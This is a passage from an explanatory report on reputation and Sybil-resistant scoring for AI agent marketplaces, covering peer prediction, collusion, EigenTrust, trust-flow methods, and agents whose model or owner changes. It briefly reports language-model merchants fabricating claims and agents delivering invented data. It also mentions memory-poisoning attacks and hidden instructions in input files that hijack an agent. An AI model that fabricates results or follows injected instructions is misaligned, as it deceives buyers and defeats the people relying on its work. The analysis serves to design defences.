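Paying reporters simply for agreeing would not work. Even after a bad result, the firm thinks the next customer will probably be satisfied, so it would earn more by reporting a good result.

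Peer prediction scores each customer's report by how well it predicts another customer's, so customers must not see that other report before filing their own. The last customer has no later report to predict, so Miller and colleagues suggest grouping the final reports, scoring each against another in the group and revealing them all at once. Peer prediction can't score a lone report, and most rated agents on Ethereum have only one reviewer.

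The method also works better for consistently poor services than for selective cheaters. Miller and colleagues assume that quality does not change, and warn that if sellers vary it strategically, one customer's experience might no longer be connected to the next customer's. If TidyTables sends empty files only to small customers, a cheated firm learns little about what a large customer will report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that without this connection, a reporter does at least as well by always filing the same report as by telling the truth.

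### How colluding reporters defeat the payments

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) gives the example of a customer, Alice, who reports on a plumber. She is paid only if her report matches another customer's. Matching good reports earn $1.54 each, and matching bad reports earn $2.62 each. If the other customer is honest, Alice earns about $1 more on average by telling the truth than by lying, whether the plumber's work was good or bad.

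When everyone is honest, reporters earn an average of about $1.40. If they all agree to report bad work regardless of its actual quality, each earns $2.62. If they all agree to always report good work, each earns $1.54, which is still more than they earn by being honest.

The thirty house customers of TidyTables could make money from false praise under this scheme. Suppose they all praise the service, the firm complains, and the market compares each report with another chosen at random. The market would then pay the house customers about $45 in total.

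Later work tries to make honesty the most profitable choice for the whole group. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) makes honest reporting pay more on average than any other equilibrium, partly by choosing the scoring rule carefully.

Jurca and Faltings instead compare each report with several others. In a group of at least four reports, a reporter earns a substantial payment only if all but one of the others agree with it. Even a good plumber occasionally disappoints a customer, so this rule rewards honest reports that include one exception. Unanimous praise earns almost nothing. Colluders could ask one member to disagree, but that member would also earn almost nothing, and so would have no reason to do it unless the others shared their payments.

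A principal who controls several identities doesn't need to persuade anyone to share payments. If it controls every report, no payment rule can make it tell the truth. Jurca and Faltings also tested groups in which some reporters remained honest and the colluders could not share payments. Protecting against collusion cost almost nothing when fewer than a third of the reporters colluded, but much more above that level. If more than half collude, no payment rule can make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the others do.

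If all reporters compare their experiences before filing, no rule can make honesty strictly better than lying, because each reporter already knows what the others experienced. Agents could exchange this information within seconds of a purchase.

The payments also depend on reporters trying to earn as much as possible. Jurca and Faltings expected automated agents to be programmed this way, but language models don't always respond to incentives, as Yang and colleagues' merchants showed.

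### Limiting the influence of unproven reporters

Without paying anyone, a market can limit how much unproven reporters affect a score. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a method called the influence limiter. They designed it for sites that recommend things such as films and books, but a registry could use it to predict whether a service will satisfy the next buyer:

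1. Each new reporter starts with a small allowance for harm.
2. When the reporter files a report, the system calculates how much harm that report could do to the prediction if it is wrong.
3. If the possible harm exceeds the allowance, the system reduces the report's influence.
4. When the buyer reports the actual result, the allowance grows if the reporter made the prediction more accurate and shrinks if it made the prediction worse.

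Suppose the system predicts a 60% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, and a new reporter's complaint, if given full weight, would lower this to 20%. One way to measure the error is to count a satisfied buyer as 1 and a cheated buyer as 0, then square the difference between the prediction and the result. If the complaint is false and the buyer is satisfied, giving the complaint full weight would raise the error from 0.4² = 0.16 to 0.8² = 0.64.

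With an allowance of 0.01, the complaint can lower the prediction only to about 58.8%. If the complaint proves correct, the reporter's allowance more than doubles. After five correct complaints of this kind, the next would count in full. If the first complaint is false, the reporter uses up the whole allowance.

The system gives each identity a starting allowance of c/n, which limits the total damage from up to n false identities to c. In the example, 100 identities with allowances of 0.01 could do at most 1 unit of net damage, about as much as two false complaints at full weight.

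An attacker can earn a larger allowance by filing accurate reports, but those reports help buyers at least as much as the later lies harm them. This holds only when help and harm are measured by prediction error. The attacker could still cause buyers a net loss of money by filing accurate reports on a thousand one-cent services and then lying about an expensive one. A market could prevent this by giving more weight to errors on larger deals.

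At first, the system also ignores most of what honest newcomers report. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest reporter grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that any method with the same protection must lose about as much in the worst case. With c = 1, raising n from 100 to 10,000 false identities would double this limit. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, a fully protected system must ignore everyone.

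The limiter needs a trustworthy result to compare with each prediction. A firm that buys hundreds of services can use its own results, but one that buys a single table a year has almost none. Firms could pool their results, but then they would have to trust each other's reports.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes another way to limit the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. In its model, the worst-case loss to each user does not depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds for several groups of honest users at once, even if their preferences conflict.

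### What a wrongly accused agent needs

None of these methods catches every lie, so an honest seller needs a way to challenge a false complaint. The seller's principal needs to learn of the complaint while the logs and the delivered file still exist. A ledger entry doesn't alert anyone, and an agent that runs only when it has a job may not see the complaint for weeks. The notice should identify the job and include the evidence, because a seller cannot answer a bare complaint of "bad quality".

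The seller also needs a chance to reply. ERC-8004 allows replies, but they do not affect the score. A scoring service could mark the complaint as disputed and give it less weight during a review. The review has to be short, or cheaters would dispute every complaint to delay the penalty.

A reviewer whom neither side chose should then examine the evidence. Charging the loser a fee can fund the review and discourage cheaters from appealing. Suppose the accused seller earns the same profits as TidyTables and has a discount factor of 0.9, so that avoiding permanent exclusion is worth $7.20. If reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly, a guilty seller has a 10% chance of winning, which is worth 72 cents, and a 90% chance of paying the fee. A fee above 80 cents therefore makes the appeal unprofitable. An honest seller would still appeal, because it has a 90% chance of winning.

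A seller of one-cent jobs has too little at stake to pay someone to read the file. If a new name costs less than an appeal, even an honest seller may abandon its old name.

If the appeal succeeds, the correction has to reach everyone who may have read the complaint, because scoring services and other agents may have stored copies. The registry should publish the correction in the same place and format as the complaint, so the software that read the complaint can find it and recalculate the score.

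Complaints should also expire, because an honest seller can't disprove every false one. If they expire after a fixed time, a cheater can leave its name unused until then. If they expire after a certain number of jobs, it can stage those jobs with accomplices. Requiring both a waiting period and further jobs with established customers would make either tactic harder.

### The danger of easy deletion

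The same procedures can help cheaters remove true complaints. Suppose 90 out of 100 complaints are true. If the registry deleted complaints whenever sellers asked, it would remove the 10 false complaints along with all 90 true ones. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time would remove 9 false complaints and 9 true ones.

Letting customers withdraw their own complaints is also risky, because a cheater can pay them to do it. Suppose TidyTables saves $1.20 on each of 100 jobs by inventing addresses, and only 20 customers notice. If it refunds each of them $2 for withdrawing their complaint, it spends $40, keeps $80 of the $120 it saved, and has no complaints in its average.

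Under ERC-8004, withdrawn complaints stay visible, so buyers can still count them. Three withdrawals among a thousand customers could easily be honest mistakes, but twenty among a hundred would be a reason to look more closely. If an independent reviewer finds a complaint was false, it should no longer count against the seller. The registry can record that decision but hide the original comment if it contains private data or text meant to manipulate other agents.

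## Which scoring methods withstand Sybil identities?

A score can withstand Sybil identities if it starts from someone the reader already trusts and makes all of a principal's identities share the trust that reaches them. If a score treats every identity alike, a principal can manipulate it by adding more identities.

### Why a market can't simply remove false identities

John Douceur named the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper. He concluded that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule out the attack unless two unrealistic conditions both hold: all participants have roughly equal resources, and they can all be tested at once.

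A buyer sees only the messages an identity sends, and one program with thirty names can send the same messages as thirty programs with different owners. The buyer can ask each identity to prove it has something scarce, such as computing power. Suppose the market sets a puzzle that takes the slowest honest agent's computer one minute. A principal with a hundred times as much computing power can solve a hundred puzzles in that time and register a hundred identities. If the market tests identities at different times, even a slow computer can pass one test after another under new names.

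Vouching has a similar weakness. If a new identity needs three existing members to vouch for it, a principal with three accepted identities can use them to admit as many more as it likes.

An authority can avoid these problems by issuing only one credential per person. Scoring methods instead let principals create any number of identities and are designed to limit what the extra ones can gain.

### How EigenTrust spreads trust

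EigenTrust, an algorithm from 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to the opinions of agents that others trust. It works in five steps:

1. Each agent takes the number of good deals it has had with another agent and subtracts the bad ones. It counts a negative result as zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so the trust it gives out always adds up to 1. An agent therefore can't gain influence by reporting a million good deals.
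3. A few pre-trusted peers, such as the founders of the network, start with all the trust.
4. In each round, every agent passes its current score on to the agents it trusts, in the proportions from step 2. A fixed share a of all trust goes back to the pre-trusted peers.
5. The algorithm repeats step 4 until the scores stop changing.

If c(i, j) is the proportion of its trust that agent i gives to agent j, and p(j) is j's share of the trust reserved for pre-trusted peers, j's new score is

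(1 − a)·[c(1, j)·t(1) + c(2, j)·t(2) + …] + a·p(j),

where t(i) is agent i's score in the previous round.

Suppose a firm is the only pre-trusted peer and a = 0.2. The firm gives 75% of its trust to NeatLists, an honest seller, and 25% to TidyTables. NeatLists gives 75% to the firm and 25% to TidyTables. TidyTables gives half to the firm and half to NeatLists. Nobody trusts the fourth agent, an accomplice of TidyTables.

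The firm starts with a score of 1. After one round, NeatLists has 0.6, TidyTables has 0.2, and the firm has the 0.2 reserved for pre-trusted peers. The scores settle at the values in the first row below. In the second row, TidyTables and its accomplice trust only each other.

| | Firm | NeatLists | TidyTables | Accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TidyTables trusts the firm and NeatLists | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0 |
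| TidyTables and its accomplice trust only each other | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

TidyTables overtakes NeatLists without doing more work. Trust that reaches the pair now goes back and forth between them, except for the 20% that returns to the firm each round. Together, they hold half the trust in the network.

More accomplices would not increase that half. If honest agents give a share q of their trust to the principal's identities, and those identities trust only each other, their combined score is

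(1 − a)·q/[a + (1 − a)·q].

Here q = 0.25, so the principal's identities get a 0.5 share of the trust whether the principal has one accomplice or a thousand. Raising a to 0.5 would reduce that share to 0.2 but make the scores depend much more on the firm's opinion. With no pre-trusted peers, a would be 0 and the principal's identities would end up with all the trust.

The protection therefore comes from whoever chooses the pre-trusted peers, which is why Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that EigenTrust is not fully distributed. EigenTrust also does little against whitewashing, because step 1 gives a known cheater the same zero as a stranger.

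### Copying an entire market

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied in 2005 whether any score could do without a trusted starting point. They considered symmetric scores, which depend only on the pattern of links between agents and stay the same if the agents exchange names. As Traupman summarises their result, every system with symmetric reputations is theoretically vulnerable to Sybil attacks. (A score that gives everyone the same number is safe, but useless.)

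Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, and a principal creates 1,000 Sybil identities that copy every deal and every report among themselves. The records then consist of two identical halves. A symmetric method must give the best seller in the real half and its copy the same score, because their records are identical, so the principal owns an identity that ties for first place.

A score measured from a particular buyer's position can distinguish the halves, since the buyer appears in only one of them. The principal can copy the buyer's name and deals, but it can't make the real buyer trust anyone in the copied half. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers provide a similar benefit. With personal scores, two buyers may see different numbers for the same seller, so the market as a whole has no single ranking to act on.

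### A thousand accomplices sharing two units of trust

Maximum flow is the most common way to calculate a personal score. It treats trust as if it ran through a network of pipes from the buyer to the seller, where each pipe's capacity is the amount of trust one agent has in the next. The seller's score is the most trust that can reach the seller through the whole network at once.

Suppose the firm trusts MapCheck, an honest data service, up to 5 units, and MapCheck trusts TidyTables up to 2. No other honest agent trusts TidyTables or its accomplices. TidyTables now creates a thousand accomplices, all of which trust each other up to 1,000 units. The total trust that can flow from the firm to TidyTables and its accomplices is still 2 units, because every path goes through MapCheck's link to TidyTables.

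A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the buyer from a group of agents. The flow between the buyer and the group cannot exceed the cut's total capacity, and new links within the group do not raise that limit.

But the accomplices share this limit only if the market adds up what they receive. Stannat and colleagues show that when the market scores each identity separately, the limit applies to each accomplice separately too. The firm can send up to 2 units to any one of the thousand accomplices, so each gets a score of 2. Each score stays within the limit, but if the firm were willing to risk $2 on every seller with that score, it could lose $2,000 in total.

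### Protecting a score or a rank

Cheng and Friedman distinguish between protecting a score's value and protecting its rank. A method protects value if no Sybil identity can get a higher score than its principal could have had without the attack. It protects rank if the principal can't use Sybil identities to overtake an agent that was ahead.

Under maximum flow, Sybil identities can't raise an agent's score, but they can sometimes raise its rank. Suppose the firm trusts TidyTables up to 3 and NeatLists up to 2, and TidyTables trusts NeatLists up to 2 because of a past purchase. TidyTables scores 3. NeatLists scores 4, with 2 units coming directly from the firm and 2 through TidyTables. The principal of TidyTables can split it into two identities, one that receives the firm's trust and another that trusts NeatLists, with no link between them. NeatLists then drops to 2, and TidyTables ranks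 first with its score still at 3.

Stannat and colleagues write that maximum flow protects both value and rank, but their reason, that no Sybil identity can score higher than the original, supports only the claim about value.

A market can protect rank by scoring each agent by the weakest link on its single best path. An agent whose best path runs through TidyTables can't score higher than TidyTables. Any agent that does score higher must get its score from a different path, which TidyTables can't cut. The drawback is that independent support no longer adds up. A seller trusted up to 2 units by each of ten unconnected agents would score no better than a seller with one such supporter.

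### Where do the links come from?

In the flow examples, the honest agents already trusted each other. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, study networks where agents start with no links and form them only by working for each other, as when users of a file-sharing network send each other files. Agents report how much work they have done and received, but nobody can check the reports. An agent with time to spare works for the applicant with the highest score.

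Seuken and Parkes assume that exchanging agents' names does not affect the scores, provided that the agent doing the scoring stays the same. They also assume that adding an agent with no recorded work changes nobody's score. They then consider three further properties:

- *Protection against misreports.* An agent can't raise its own score or lower a competitor's by lying about work.
- *Transitive trust.* If TidyTables has worked for the firm, and others have worked for TidyTables, the firm will work for them too. In the strong form, this applies to any number of others. In the weak form, it need apply to only one.
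- *Resistance to Sybil attacks.* A strongly beneficial attack brings in unlimited work in return for a fixed amount of honest work. A weakly beneficial attack brings in at least some extra work.

A scoring method provably can't combine protection against misreports, strong transitive trust and resistance to strongly beneficial attacks. Suppose TidyTables does 10 units of work for the firm, then falsely reports that three fake agents have each done 10 units for TidyTables. The firm can't distinguish them from real agents, because the scores don't depend on names. If it would work for three real agents on TidyTables' word, it must also work for the fake ones, and TidyTables can repeat the attack with a thousand more.

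A method with weak transitive trust can resist strongly beneficial attacks. Seuken and Parkes describe one that keeps a balance for each agent that refers others. When the firm works for someone because TidyTables recommended them, TidyTables' balance falls, and at zero its recommendations stop counting. In the example, TidyTables could still collect 10 units and an accomplice another 10, so 10 units of honest work would earn 20. Any method that has weak transitive trust and protects against misreports allows some attack of this kind.

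The firm could prevent even that by deducting the accomplice's 10 units from TidyTables' own score. But an agent would then lower its own score whenever it truthfully reported that someone had worked for it, so it would have a reason not to report the work.

### How loose can a guarantee be?

Stannat and colleagues object that the 2011 version of the impossibility result did not count the attacker's initial honest work against the gains from the attack. Seuken and Parkes do count that work in their 2014 paper. Stannat and colleagues divide the combined score of all the attacker's identities by the score that the same honest work would earn under one name. An attack is strongly beneficial if this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds identities.

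They prove that a method resists such attacks if it meets these conditions:

- An agent gets a score only if a chain of recorded work connects it to the observer.
- Identities side by side behind the same agent score no more in total than one identity would.
- The total score of a chain of identities stays finite, however long the chain.
- An extra path adds no more to an agent's score than it would if it were the only path.
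- Trust that passes through several agents can't exceed the weakest link.

The second condition directly limits a crowd of accomplices, but it can also lower honest sellers' scores. If ten good sellers have worked only for MapCheck, they must share the score that one of them could have had alone.

Even a method that meets all five conditions may allow large gains. An attacker that obtained $1,000 of work for each $1 it contributed would still have a finite ratio. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may seem loose but argue that they stop an attacker from consuming unlimited work without contributing unlimited work.

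A limit on scores may not limit losses. Personalised PageRank spreads trust from one observer much as EigenTrust spreads it from pre-trusted peers, and no score can exceed 1. Yet an attacker can exploit it by adding a single accomplice and creating two very strong links between them. If buyers always choose the seller with the highest score, a small increase in score can win the attacker every order. Stannat and colleagues must therefore also assume that limited scores lead to limited work before they can apply their result to actual losses.

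### Capping payments with AgentValve

*AgentValve* makes the limit apply to money. It builds on Bazaar, a 2011 design for online marketplaces, and measures trust between agents in the currency they use for payments. Each purchase follows these steps:

1. The buyer finds one or more chains of trust that lead to the seller and have enough unused capacity for the payment.
2. A program on the blockchain checks the chains, pays the seller and reserves the amount of the payment on every link.
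3. If the buyer reports good work, the program releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, equal to the payment.
4. If the buyer gives a neutral report, or none before a deadline, the program releases the reserved trust and adds nothing.
5. If the buyer reports bad work, the program permanently removes the reserved trust from every link.

Suppose again that the firm trusts MapCheck up to $5 and MapCheck trusts TidyTables up to $2. If the firm pays TidyTables $2, the payment uses up all the trust on the link from MapCheck to TidyTables, so none of the thousand accomplices can receive a payment through that link until the firm reports. If the firm reports the empty file, the link disappears and the firm's trust in MapCheck falls to $3. The firm does not get its $2 back, but other buyers can't lose money the same way.

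Under AgentValve's rule, the total that honest buyers have at risk at any moment can't exceed the trust that honest agents have extended to the attacker's identities. The paper tests this on a network of 1,055 agent owners and 1,628 links, built from payments between the owners on Ethereum from January to August 2026. It marks five parts of the network as hostile and adds as many as 10,000 Sybil identities to each. The added identities did not raise the losses permitted by AgentValve's rule, but permitted losses rose 10,000-fold under two simpler rules, one that counted good reports and one that added up reported payments.

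The test's design guaranteed this result, because it kept the honest links fixed while adding identities. The result shows that the software works as the proof requires, but it doesn't show how easily real attackers could win honest agents' trust.

The limit also covers only what is at risk at any one time. TidyTables can raise it by doing good work, because every satisfied buyer adds a link. It can also repeatedly take $2 from buyers who don't notice invented addresses. If a buyer files no report by the deadline, the reserved trust is released, and if the buyer mistakenly files a good report, TidyTables gains more trust. A hundred unnoticed frauds of $2 would cost buyers $200, although no more than $2 was ever at risk at once. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to notice, but it would also keep trust that honest sellers need reserved for longer.

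### What a false complaint can destroy

A malicious buyer can use this system to destroy trust between honest agents. It pays an honest seller through a chain of honest agents, then falsely reports bad work, which removes trust from every link in the chain. The attack costs money because the buyer must first pay honest sellers to get a link into the honest network. If a chain can have at most ten links, each dollar the buyer pays to honest agents can destroy at most $9 of trust between them.

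In tests on the Ethereum network, the average damage ranged from 50 cents to $3.60 per dollar the attacker spent, depending on the longest chain allowed. An artificial chain of sixteen links reached the maximum of $15. The attacker's true cost may be lower than these figures suggest, since it keeps what it bought and may get a refund from a seller.

Shorter chains would reduce the damage but block more honest payments. On the Ethereum network, *AgentValve* approved 13% of test payments when it allowed only one chain of up to two links. With up to eight chains of ten links, it approved 50%. Another 44% could not be approved at any chain length because there was too little trust between buyer and seller. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, two chains of up to eight links were enough to approve 99% of payments.

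The Ethereum network was also fragile. Removing its most important link disconnected 12% of the pairs of agents that had a path between them, and removing five links disconnected 30%. These figures may understate the fragility, because the researchers treated every past payment as if the buyer had been satisfied.

### Rating sellers from past payments

Anduin, the method that Ramji and colleagues propose, uses existing x402 payments to recommend sellers, so it doesn't need reports or a new payment system. It follows paths from the buyer to a provider the buyer has already paid, then to another customer of that provider, and finally to a seller that this customer has also paid.

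For example, suppose the firm has paid MapCheck $4. One other customer has paid $8 each to MapCheck and NeatLists, and a second has paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues calculate NeatLists' score in three ways:

- *Basic flow.* Both customers have to share the firm's $4 of trust, so NeatLists scores 4.
- *Summed flow.* Each customer can use its own copy of the $4. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, for a score of 5.
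- *Amplified flow.* The two customers pool their copies, which gives them $8 of trust to share. NeatLists scores 8.

The principal of TidyTables can make its thirty house customers pay TidyTables as often as it likes, since the money stays in its own wallets. But to create a path from the firm, the customers also have to pay MapCheck, and the principal doesn't get that money back. If they pay MapCheck $8 in total, TidyTables can score at most 8 under any of the three methods, no matter how many customers split the payment.

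Ramji and colleagues tested the methods on 90 days of payments up to June 2026. They measured how often each method's top recommendation was the new provider that the buyer went on to pay. They also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to reach first place, or the top 25, in the recommendations for all 813 buyers in the test.

| Method | Buyer's actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
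|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Customers shared with the buyer's providers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Spending by those shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Basic flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow was nearly as accurate as counting shared customers and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Basic flow often gave several sellers the same top score, so it rarely ranked the buyer's chosen seller first. When all customers were counted, it was very expensive to manipulate a seller's rank to first place but cheap to get the seller into the top 25.

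The $8,259 for amplified flow is about 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent, or roughly $10 a buyer. This would discourage TidyTables, which gains $1.20 from cheating on one order. But a place in the top 25 costs only 68 cents a buyer, and some buyers may look that far down a list that averages 381 sellers.

These tests measure whether a buyer chose a seller, not whether the seller did good work. They also cover only 0.6% of the 136,646 buyers in the data. Most of the others made no further payments in the following 30 days, and the method may work less well for buyers who rarely return.

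### When the payment record includes the cheater

The limit on an attacker's score depends on two assumptions. Ramji and colleagues assume that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer has already paid. Their proof also assumes that no honest buyer has paid the seller the attacker is promoting.

The firm breaks the first assumption when it pays TidyTables $2 for an empty file. TidyTables is now one of the firm's known providers, and the thirty house customers are also customers of TidyTables. If each pays at least $2 to TidyTables and $2 to CleanRows, the principal's new name, CleanRows gets a score of 60 under summed or amplified flow. Anduin could then recommend CleanRows to the firm that TidyTables cheated. The money paid all stays with the principal, and at the study's fee of 1.7 cents per payment, the sixty payments would cost about $1.02.

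The firm can prevent this by removing TidyTables from its known providers as soon as it sees the empty file. But if TidyTables sends a table with invented addresses and the firm doesn't check them, the firm won't know to remove it.

Real customers violate the second assumption. If another customer of MapCheck pays TidyTables and receives a bad table, its payment improves TidyTables' score as much as a satisfied customer's would. The principal spends nothing on this, so an established seller that starts to cheat may keep a good score for as long as past payments to it count.

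The cost estimates also count everything the attacker pays honest providers as a loss. If the principal needs map data anyway, it can have its house customers buy the data from MapCheck and gain a better score at no extra cost.

### What honest newcomers pay

An honest newcomer without links looks the same as a new Sybil identity, and trust-flow methods give both a score of zero. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes trade-offs between making a reputation system Sybil-resistant, keeping it general and avoiding trusted parties. Most systems admit newcomers by relying on a trusted party or by charging them, much as markets with cheap names charge dues.

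*AgentValve* does both. A new seller pays a non-refundable fee to receive an equal amount of trust from a TrustRoot, an agent that the system's founders chose to trust. A seller that pays $2 can therefore take one $2 order at a time. If it cheats and the buyer reports it, it has gained no more than the fee it paid. An honest seller that makes a profit of 80 cents a job recovers the $2 fee after three jobs. To take ten $2 orders at once, it has to pay $20, which takes 25 jobs to recover.

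The fee grows with order size, so it doesn't shut out small sellers the way a fixed entry fee can. Blockchain charges are a bigger obstacle for them. Registering and receiving a first link would cost about 6 to 28 cents on Ethereum, which is the profit on 14 to 70 one-cent jobs. Approving even the simplest purchase costs 4 to 21 cents, while the median x402 payment is one cent.

Each TrustRoot also has a limited budget, so a newcomer may have to wait even if it can pay the fee. The limit protects buyers if many newcomers turn out to be Sybil identities. A new buyer doesn't pay the fee, because it can make its first purchase through a TrustRoot that already trusts the seller.

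Anduin has no entry fee, but it can't recommend a new seller to a buyer until someone who shares a provider with that buyer has paid the seller. In the tests, a seller needed at least two customers to appear at all. A newcomer has to find those customers by other means, perhaps by offering lower prices. It could also create fake customers that spend money at popular providers, as an attacker would, but this would cost an honest seller as much as it costs a cheat.

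New buyers get no recommendations until they have paid someone. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting them with a list of approved providers, so a buyer's first purchases depend on whoever approves the list.

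## Who can be sanctioned when an agent has been altered, sold or replaced?

Every score described so far belongs to a name, but the program or owner behind that name can change. Suppose TidyTables cleans address lists honestly for a year. Its principal then switches to a cheaper language model that invents addresses, or sells the name to a stranger. The registry still shows a year of good reports, even though the program that earned them is gone, and perhaps its owner too.

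### What can change behind a name?

An agent has several parts. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists the model, its standing instructions, its stored memory, its tools, the software that connects them, and the text the model is currently reading. A principal can replace any of these and keep the agent's name. Parts often change without bad intent, because companies that host models update them without notice.

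Outsiders can change an agent too. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a success rate of 98.2%. An address list could contain hidden instructions that the model behind TidyTables follows. The next buyer would then get bad work from a well-rated seller whose principal had done nothing wrong.

*AI Identity* (2026) notes that a program's behaviour can't serve as a sign of its identity, because the same prompt may lead to different actions on different occasions. A rival can also imitate a trusted agent by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. The imitation may seem just as reliable to buyers, although nobody has dealt with its owner before.

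Even when an agent has not been altered, sold or replaced, a complaint may concern only one of its many running copies. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each copy, or instance, an identifier like an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Hu and colleagues object that inspectors must recertify a modified aircraft, while a principal can modify an agent in secret. That is a good reason not to rely on the identifier to predict the agent's behavior, but an investigator could still use it to find out which copy served the firm and whether someone had hijacked that copy.

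### Can reputation work on a language model?

Hu and colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper than hidden changes. In their view, reputation works only if eight conditions hold:

1. The rated party keeps the same identity.
2. Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
3. It stays in the market for further deals.
4. Both the party and the community remember what happened.
5. Others can observe its behaviour or learn about it from reports.
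6. Losing its reputation hurts it.
7. A new identity is expensive.
8. Others learn from seeing it punished.

People roughly meet these conditions because each of us has one body, which persists, suffers and can't be copied, but language-model agents don't meet them. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it is in use, so punishment doesn't change them. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been in jail for misconduct. The agent may write contritely about what it has learned, but the lesson disappears when someone clears the text it is reading.

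This argument sets a stricter condition than deterrence requires. A sanction can deter an agent that feels nothing if its behaviour responds to the expected consequences. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode gave every time when later donors could read reports, and never gave without them. Its weights were the same in both cases, and it needed no memory of past punishment because the prompt described the consequences each time. An agent can therefore respond to sanctions as long as someone keeps telling it about them. Without such reminders, it may not. Yang and colleagues' merchants kept fabricating claims until a note prompted them to think about their falling sales.

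Hu and colleagues also overstate the effect of free names. They cite Friedman and Resnick for the claim that cooperation collapses when names are free, but Friedman and Resnick's traders keep cooperating by making newcomers pay dues.

The argument is stronger when records are used for prediction. Four hundred good reports are little help to a buyer in judging the accuracy of a model that the principal installed yesterday. How much predictive value a record loses depends on how differently the new parts behave, which Hu and colleagues do not measure. They instead cite inflated ratings on Airbnb, and conclude that if reputation works poorly for people, it must be meaningless for agents. But the inflation comes largely from the way guests rate, so it doesn't show that changes in the hosts made the ratings useless.

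### Is it enough to punish the principal?

A sanction can deter cheating even if it affects only the principal, because in the deterrence condition the principal both gains from cheating and bears the later loss of business. Agents are easy to change, so their records are a poor guide to how they will behave. But this also means that a principal who loses orders can correct an agent the same day by rewriting its instructions, which an employer can't do with a dishonest employee.

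Hu and colleagues accept this reply where an agent has an identifiable operator. They use it themselves to explain why companies have reputations without having bodies. A company's shareholders, executives and employees bear its losses, and this is also true of a company that runs agents.

They expect the reply to fail as agents hire other agents. Suppose TidyTables passes the address list to a second agent, which passes it to another that invents a third of the entries. The principal of TidyTables takes the blame for work it hardly controlled. Punishing the principal can still be useful, because it chose the subcontractor and can test ten addresses before delivery. If the principal can't detect the fault at a reasonable cost, the penalty makes it bear the loss, as an insurer would, without improving the work.

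Some agents may have no principal. Hu and colleagues mention agents created by other agents, agents abandoned by their owners, and agents that hold their own wallets and pay for their own computing. They believe the market is moving this way, but they don't estimate how many such agents exist. A boycott would have no principal to deter, but it could still cut off an agent's income until the agent eventually can't pay for its computing. A stake could compensate the agent's victims in the meantime.

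Hu and colleagues discuss a legal proposal that would instead create a kind of company run by AI agents and owned by people. The company could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. A buyer could then sue it even if no person had approved the deal.

### Buying a good name

A principal can also escape the consequences of its conduct by selling its agent's identity. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer to another wallet. Under Ethereum's specification, a transfer clears the agent's registered payment wallet, but reports about the agent refer to the token's number and so pass to the new owner.

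The ledger shows the token's transfer, and a careful buyer could treat it as a warning. But the owner can instead hand over the private key that controls the wallet, or sell the company that holds the wallet. The token then stays in the same wallet, so the ledger doesn't show the sale.

In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) studied a market where customers see a business's record but can't see when its owner changes. Good names then have a price, because a new owner can charge customers more from the first day. Tadelis proved that competent owners can't be the only ones who buy good names. If they were, customers would trust those names so much that incompetent owners would profit from buying them too.

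The dues in the earlier example give an idea of what a name might cost. A newcomer selling the same service as TidyTables must do two jobs without profit. It gives up 80 cents now and 80 cents in the next round, which is worth 72 cents today, so it would pay up to $1.52 for an established name. A cheater that buys the name at that price and robs one customer of $2 has 48 cents left, less than the 80 cents from an honest job. If it can rob two customers before the first complaint appears, it takes $4 and has $2.48 left, compared with $1.60 from two honest jobs, and it can then buy another name.

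An owner who can sell a name has a reason to keep its record clean until the sale, and banning sales would remove that reason. In *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis (2002) found that this incentive can be as strong for an owner about to retire as for a young one. He also found that the economy can be worse off if customers see when names change hands. If customers stop trusting a name as soon as it is sold, the name sells for little, and an owner who plans to leave has less to lose by cheating.

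### Which records should survive a change?

A registry can keep some reports and erase others, depending on who or what each one describes. A report on accuracy describes the software, while a report that a seller kept the money and refused a refund mostly describes the principal.

| What changed | Reports on quality | Reports on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt or tools, but not the owner | Start a new record and show the old one separately | Keep |
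| Owner, but not the software | Keep | Start a new record, and leave the old one with the previous owner |
| Both | Start a new record | Start a new record, and leave the old one with the previous owner |
| Only the name | Keep | Keep |

When a name is sold, open complaints should stay with the previous owner, who could otherwise start again with a clean record. They should also stay with the name, so that buyers have a reason to check for them before paying.

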